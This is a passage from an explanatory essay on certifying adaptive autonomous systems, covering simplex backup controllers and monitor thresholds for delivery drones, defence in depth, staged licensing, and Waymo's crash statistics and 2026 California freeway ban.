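| 0.2 | 21 | 7 updates |

The controller that learns fastest looks best in a test with fresh measurements. But if the measurements are two updates old, it keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, and its estimate swings further and further from the true weight. A controller's time-delay margin is the longest delay it can tolerate. Testers can measure this margin by adding delay in a simulator until the system becomes unstable, so an authority could set one pass mark for the margin and another for the speed of convergence.

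For some controllers, engineers can prove stability mathematically. They look for a quantity that combines the tracking error with the error in the learned values, much as energy combines speed and height, and show that it can never increase. The proof depends on their model of the aircraft and may fail if the model leaves out flexible wings or a limit on how fast the control surfaces can move, the limit the X-15 had reached.

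A stable system may also have learned less than it seems to. A drone hovering in still air can hold its position perfectly once it knows the parcel's weight, but it learns almost nothing about how the parcel affects its response to a gust. A convergence test therefore needs varied manoeuvres. The proofs also get harder as engineers replace a few adjustable values with a large neural network.

The FAA suggests that learning systems may need active monitoring or recurrent certification, while Tate and colleagues expect most of them to need continuous certification. Repeating the tests works only if something limits how much the system can change between them. Otherwise, a drone could pass and become dangerous a day later. If learning could raise a drone's failure rate by at most 0.1 per 10,000 a day, an allowed increase of 5 per 10,000 would last at least 50 days. A monitor that blocks larger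 changes might enforce this limit.

Recurrent certification would also require a lot of testing for a fleet whose drones learn separately. For 500 drones, even the 59 landings each that support a 95 per cent success rate would add up to 29,500 landings per round. The manufacturer could avoid most of these by combining what the drones learn into one new version and testing that before release, which would make the fleet a learned system again.

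## Backups, staged permission and evidence from service

No authority can list every condition a delivery drone will meet, so it needs safeguards against the ones its tests missed. A simpler backup system can take over when the drone gets into trouble. The authority can also start with a narrow permission, widen it gradually, and narrow it again if it finds problems in service records.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

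In the simplex architecture, a complex controller flies the drone most of the time. This controller may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. When a monitor detects that the drone is too close to danger, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the design to papers from 1998 and 2001, the second of which described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is highly optimised, and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

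*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, turns this idea into an aviation standard. ASTM intended it for drones but says the method may also suit aircraft with pilots.

| Part in F3269 | What it does | Example on a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work without the usual assurance evidence | A neural network flies to the customer's garden |
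| Input manager | Checks data before the other safety parts use them | It rejects a distance reading that jumps by 30 metres in an instant |
| Safety monitor | Looks for danger and chooses who has control | It compares the distance to the nearest building with the stopping distance |
| Switch | Passes on only the chosen controller's commands | It cuts the network off from the motors |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | It brakes to a hover, then lands on a reserve pad |

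Nagarajan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explain that every part except the complex function needs the design assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If flying the drone is a level B function, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet level B. The design therefore moves the same requirement to software simple enough for reviewers to trace line by line.

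This protection is attractive for adaptive systems because it doesn't depend on the complex controller staying the same. The 2021 edition of F3269 allows upgrades to the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, and one appendix covers an adaptive neural network that controls a drone. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats the simplex design as a practical complement to other evidence when engineers can't completely verify a realistic learned system.

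### How early the monitor must act

In F3269, the bound is the limit of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole backup system. The trigger threshold is the point where the monitor intervenes, so it has to be far enough from the bound to leave time to recover.

If a drone flies towards a building at speed *v*, takes time *t* to detect the danger and switch controllers, and then brakes at a steady rate *a*, the distance it needs is:

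*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

At 20 metres per second, the drone covers 10 metres in the half second it takes to detect and switch, then another 40 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor's threshold must therefore be at least 50 metres from the building, or 52 metres if the bound is 2 metres from the wall.

| Case | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 50 m |
| Detection and switching take 1 second | 60 m |
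| A heavy parcel reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| The drone flies at 25 m/s | 75 m |
| The network is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the danger appears | 56.6 m |

Engineers can easily overlook the last case, in which the network is still in control during the half second before the switch and accelerates the drone towards the building. With the threshold at 50 metres, the drone would hit the building at about 8 metres per second. They therefore have to assume the worst command the network can give, particularly if it is still learning and its usual behaviour may change.

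The sensors also need enough range. If the monitor can reliably detect a wall only within 40 metres, the drone has to stay below about 17.6 metres per second to stop in time. A fixed threshold of 50 metres would be useless in a suburb, where there is nearly always a building closer than that. At 5 metres per second, the drone needs only 5 metres to stop, so the threshold should change with speed, as F3269 permits.

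The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the network. If it does this as soon as the drone is 50 metres from the wall, the network may fly straight back towards it, and the two controllers could keep taking over from each other. Requiring a larger distance before the network regains control would reduce this switching.

### Where a backup can help

Everywhere the drone flies, a backup needs a monitor that can detect the danger and a recovery function that can deal with it. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that where either is missing, engineers must fill the gap or keep the complex function out.

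| Place | Can the monitor detect the danger? | Can the backup make the drone safe? | May the network fly there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field in daylight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Street with thin overhead wires | No | Yes | No |
| Crowded square | Yes | No, because there is nowhere to land | No |

The simplex design works best against errors that show up in a few measurable quantities, such as speed and distance. A monitor can check the distance to a wall with simple arithmetic, but to detect that the network has mistaken a reflection in a pond for a landing pad, it would have to recognise landing pads itself, and might then be as complicated as the network. Engineers can sometimes use a simpler check, such as whether the drone is within a metre of the pad's registered position, but this fails if a customer moves the pad.

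Engineers disagree about whether they must verify the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Another school does not assume the backup is safe and has the system check each recovery manoeuvre during operation. If a new manoeuvre fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed.

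*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks of this kind can replace advance verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the design still prevented collisions. This approach allows a more capable backup, but it relies on an accurate prediction of how the aircraft will move. For a drone in swirling wind, a simple verified backup seems safer.

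### Testing the backup itself

The authority has to measure missed alarms, false alarms, switching delay and the safety of the fallback. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one delivery in 1,000, the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these errors, and the backup fails one in 1,000 times that it takes over. If these events are independent, the probability of a failure on any delivery is about:

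0.001 × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.000002

Confirming a rate of two in a million directly would take about 1.5 million clean deliveries. Testing the network, monitor and backup separately would take about 4,100 clean tests each, or 12,300 in all, for the same overall confidence of 95 per cent. But the monitor and backup have to be tested in dangerous situations, and these must resemble the errors the network makes in practice.

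The independence assumption can also fail. If the network and monitor share a camera, and glare from a low sun blinds both on one delivery in 10,000, the true failure rate could be at least fifty times the calculated rate.

False alarms affect safety as well as convenience. If the monitor intervenes unnecessarily on one delivery in 100 and the backup fails one time in 1,000, false alarms alone cause one failure in 100,000 deliveries, five times as many as the dangerous errors that get past the monitor and backup. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore make the drone more dangerous by causing more false alarms.

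The slowest switches matter more than the average switching delay. If one switch in 100 takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5, a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs another 6 metres to stop in that case. Testers should measure the delay while the onboard computer is busiest. They should also start the backup in difficult flight conditions, because after a network error the drone may be tilting, descending quickly and carrying a heavy parcel.

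Tate and colleagues describe protective software on the Boeing 787 that nobody tested. A check for misaligned packets of transponder data became part of the aircraft's error-handling software, but the developers set no standard for how the error handler should behave and did not monitor it during testing. They therefore didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

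For a drone that learns in operation, the authority also has to track how often the backup takes over. If the network's dangerous errors rise from one delivery in 1,000 to one in 50, the overall failure rate rises twentyfold, even though the monitor and backup work as well as before. With a limit on takeovers, the authority would notice the rise before many accidents happened.

### Diversity and defence in depth

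Nuclear engineers have long planned for protective equipment to fail. They use defence in depth, which means building several layers of protection, each of which can still help if the previous one fails. In a reactor, the control system keeps conditions normal, the protection system shuts the reactor down if conditions become abnormal, emergency cooling removes the remaining heat, and the containment building holds in radioactive material.

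Diversity means making the layers different enough that one fault is unlikely to disable several of them. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, reports that software faults shared by every identical copy are the main concern of this kind, based on operating experience with digital nuclear controls. Design diversity is the established defence.

A simple model shows why copies help so little. Let each of two channels fail with probability *p* when needed, and let a share *β* of those failures affect both. The probability that both fail is approximately:

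*P* = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *β* is 10 per cent, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. A third identical copy would leave the first term unchanged. Making the second channel different enough to cut *β* to 1 per cent would reduce the probability that both fail to about 1.1 in 100,000. As with programs written by separate teams, it is difficult to find out how often failures coincide.

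For the drone, a diverse backup might use radar instead of the camera, with its own computer and software written by another team. A parachute could add a layer of protection that doesn't depend on finding a safe place to land. Routes that avoid playgrounds would reduce the harm if everything on board failed.

Nuclear regulators appear to be applying these older principles to AI. *GURU* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules, expects physics-based models to be used in roles that are significant for safety. Operators could still use a learned model to find more efficient ways to run a plant, with a calculation based on physical laws determining whether each was safe. In 2026, as described earlier, eleven regulators and technical bodies also judged that their existing positions on nuclear software apply to machine learning.

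### Licensing a machine in stages

In 2016, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed to the US Air Force that adaptive systems be licensed in roughly the way governments license drivers. A driving licence covers certain vehicles and purposes, and the authority issues it on evidence such as the applicant's age, training, road test and record. The licence shows that this evidence is good enough for the permission given, but doesn't prove that the holder will always drive well.

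For a machine, the evidence would go into a set of dependability cases. Each contains a claim, such as "the drone will not hit obstacles", along with the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. The evidence could include mathematical proofs, test results, comparisons with ideal behaviour, earlier certifications and experience in similar conditions. The developer's track record might count too.

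To compare behaviour with an ideal, testers need what Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. It consists of a standard for good behaviour, a way to compare the system's actions with that standard, and a score. Testers don't have to know the best action in advance. For example, choosing a route over rough ground may be difficult, but they can easily tell afterwards if a vehicle got stuck.

Their main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own routes and has trouble with strong wind and tall obstacles. The authority would first license it for light wind over flat ground. The next licences would cover either stronger wind or obstructed ground, but not both, and a general licence would come last. Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Strong wind and obstacles together still need their own stage, because a drone that copes with each separately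 may fail when the wind pushes it towards a tree.

An authority could limit the number of drones in service in a similar way. Ten delivery drones, each making 20 deliveries a day, would complete 6,000 in a month. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, they would fail about six times, and the authority would almost certainly notice. A fleet of 500 would fail about 300 times in the same month. If the failure rate were one in 10,000, the ten drones would have about an even chance of a month without a failure, but a second stage with 100 drones would reveal the problem, again after about six failures.

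Systems that learn would have to repeat tests at regular intervals or after particular events to keep their licences. A growing mismatch between a unit's decisions and the oracle's standard could trigger a recall. If learning had narrowed the conditions a system could handle, its operator might reset it to its original state. Tate and colleagues acknowledged that methods were not yet good enough to put learning systems into the field.

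The comparison with drivers has limits. An examiner can learn enough from a short road test because people have a lot in common. Someone who stops for a child on a bicycle will almost certainly stop for a child on a scooter, but a neural network might not. A machine should therefore have to pass far more tests than a person before it gets even a restricted licence.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends many of the same methods, including iterative testing, assurance cases, run-time assurance, certification by task and testing after acceptance. It warns that components whose inner workings are hidden may perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. The guidebook advises test teams but doesn't create a licence that a system could lose. Tate and colleagues' proposal goes further and would make each permission depend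 on the evidence for it.

Permits for driverless cars are probably the closest existing equivalent to staged permission. California has separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one, and deployment, which allows public use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, also expands in steps. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. Each step produces evidence for the next, provided the authority can tell what that evidence covers.

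### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
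| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal rules require, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, and exclude freeways. Waymo weights these figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upwards because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction would be roughly 74 per cent.

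Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with the 404 expected of human drivers over the same distance. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. A single average would hide this variation, as it did for the drones that failed in gusts.

An independent study reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of driverless vehicles' crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

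The choice of human benchmark matters more than these similar percentages suggest. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its cars use. They also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes. Waymo's cars still had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark by one method and 76 per cent fewer by the other. An authority that combined one method's crash count with the other's benchmark could get a very different answer.

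Small samples are another problem. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

Some of the reduction in injuries may have occurred because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer, although it doesn't rule out a small effect.

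In the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more serious objection. Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles belong to systems no longer on the road. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the data would make each comparison less certain, and it points out that recent miles make up most of the total.

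For common outcomes such as injury crashes, an authority could monitor each version separately. At the current rate, 10 million miles would produce about seven injury crashes. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a new version could cover that distance within weeks. If the authority investigated any version with 12 or more injury crashes over that distance, it would investigate a version with an unchanged injury rate about 4 per cent of the time and one with double the rate about 69 per cent of the time. This would be useful protection against a bad update, but it would work only after people had been hurt.

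Researchers can make these comparisons only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Teoh and colleagues note that no national rule in the United States requires companies to publish mileage, and they recommend standard reporting by month and location. They also consider their method unsustainable, because researchers can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow. An authority that grants permission in stages could make mileage reports a condition of the permit.

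### Rare events and unfamiliar roads

Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a system would need to drive to show that it matches the human fatality rate, but their figure assumed a single unchanging system and no deaths. At the rate they used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about fatal crashes in the areas where it operates, so it doesn't report them separately.

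Rarer faults can easily remain hidden. If a fault causes one fatal crash per billion miles on average, there is about a 76 per cent chance that none will happen in 271 million miles. A fleet that later drives 5 billion miles a year would have about five such crashes annually. Mileage is also weak evidence about faults that affect the whole fleet at once, such as a bad map update, because the number of updates matters more than the distance driven.

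The total may provide almost no evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Waymo's cities have little snow, so neither its record nor its human benchmark covers driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

Waymo's comparison, for example, leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, so the 82 per cent reduction applies only to surface streets.

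On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Sataua. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective action, and Waymo had begun gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV placed the restriction on both the deployment and driverless-testing permits. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market but continued its service on surface streets. It said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

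These incidents don't appear in crash counts, which is one reason crash counts aren't enough. If one in 200 entries into a closure led to a car hitting a worker, ten entries would pass without an injury about 95 per cent of the time, so the repeated entries were a warning even though nobody was hurt. An authority could also examine the times a delivery drone's backup takes over, which are far more common than accidents. A fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day, with a necessary takeover on one in 1,000, would produce 3,650 takeovers a year.

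Like any delay in approval, the ban could lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are safer on freeways, on average, than human drivers. But nobody has enough freeway miles to show this, and the road workers exposed to the risk did not choose to ride in a driverless taxi. Restricting only freeway driving fits the evidence, which is strong for surface streets but thin for freeways.

The restriction will stay until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Driving more ordinary freeway miles would show this slowly, because most contain no closures. Under the zero-failure rule, if the cars stayed out of all 59 independently chosen closures, that would support a success rate of at least 95 per cent, and staying out of all 299 would support at least 99 per cent. Road crews should choose the layouts of cones, signs and lights,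 and keep them secret until the test. Because the corrections made in May failed, the authority should also include closures unlike those Waymo's engineers used to develop the new fix.
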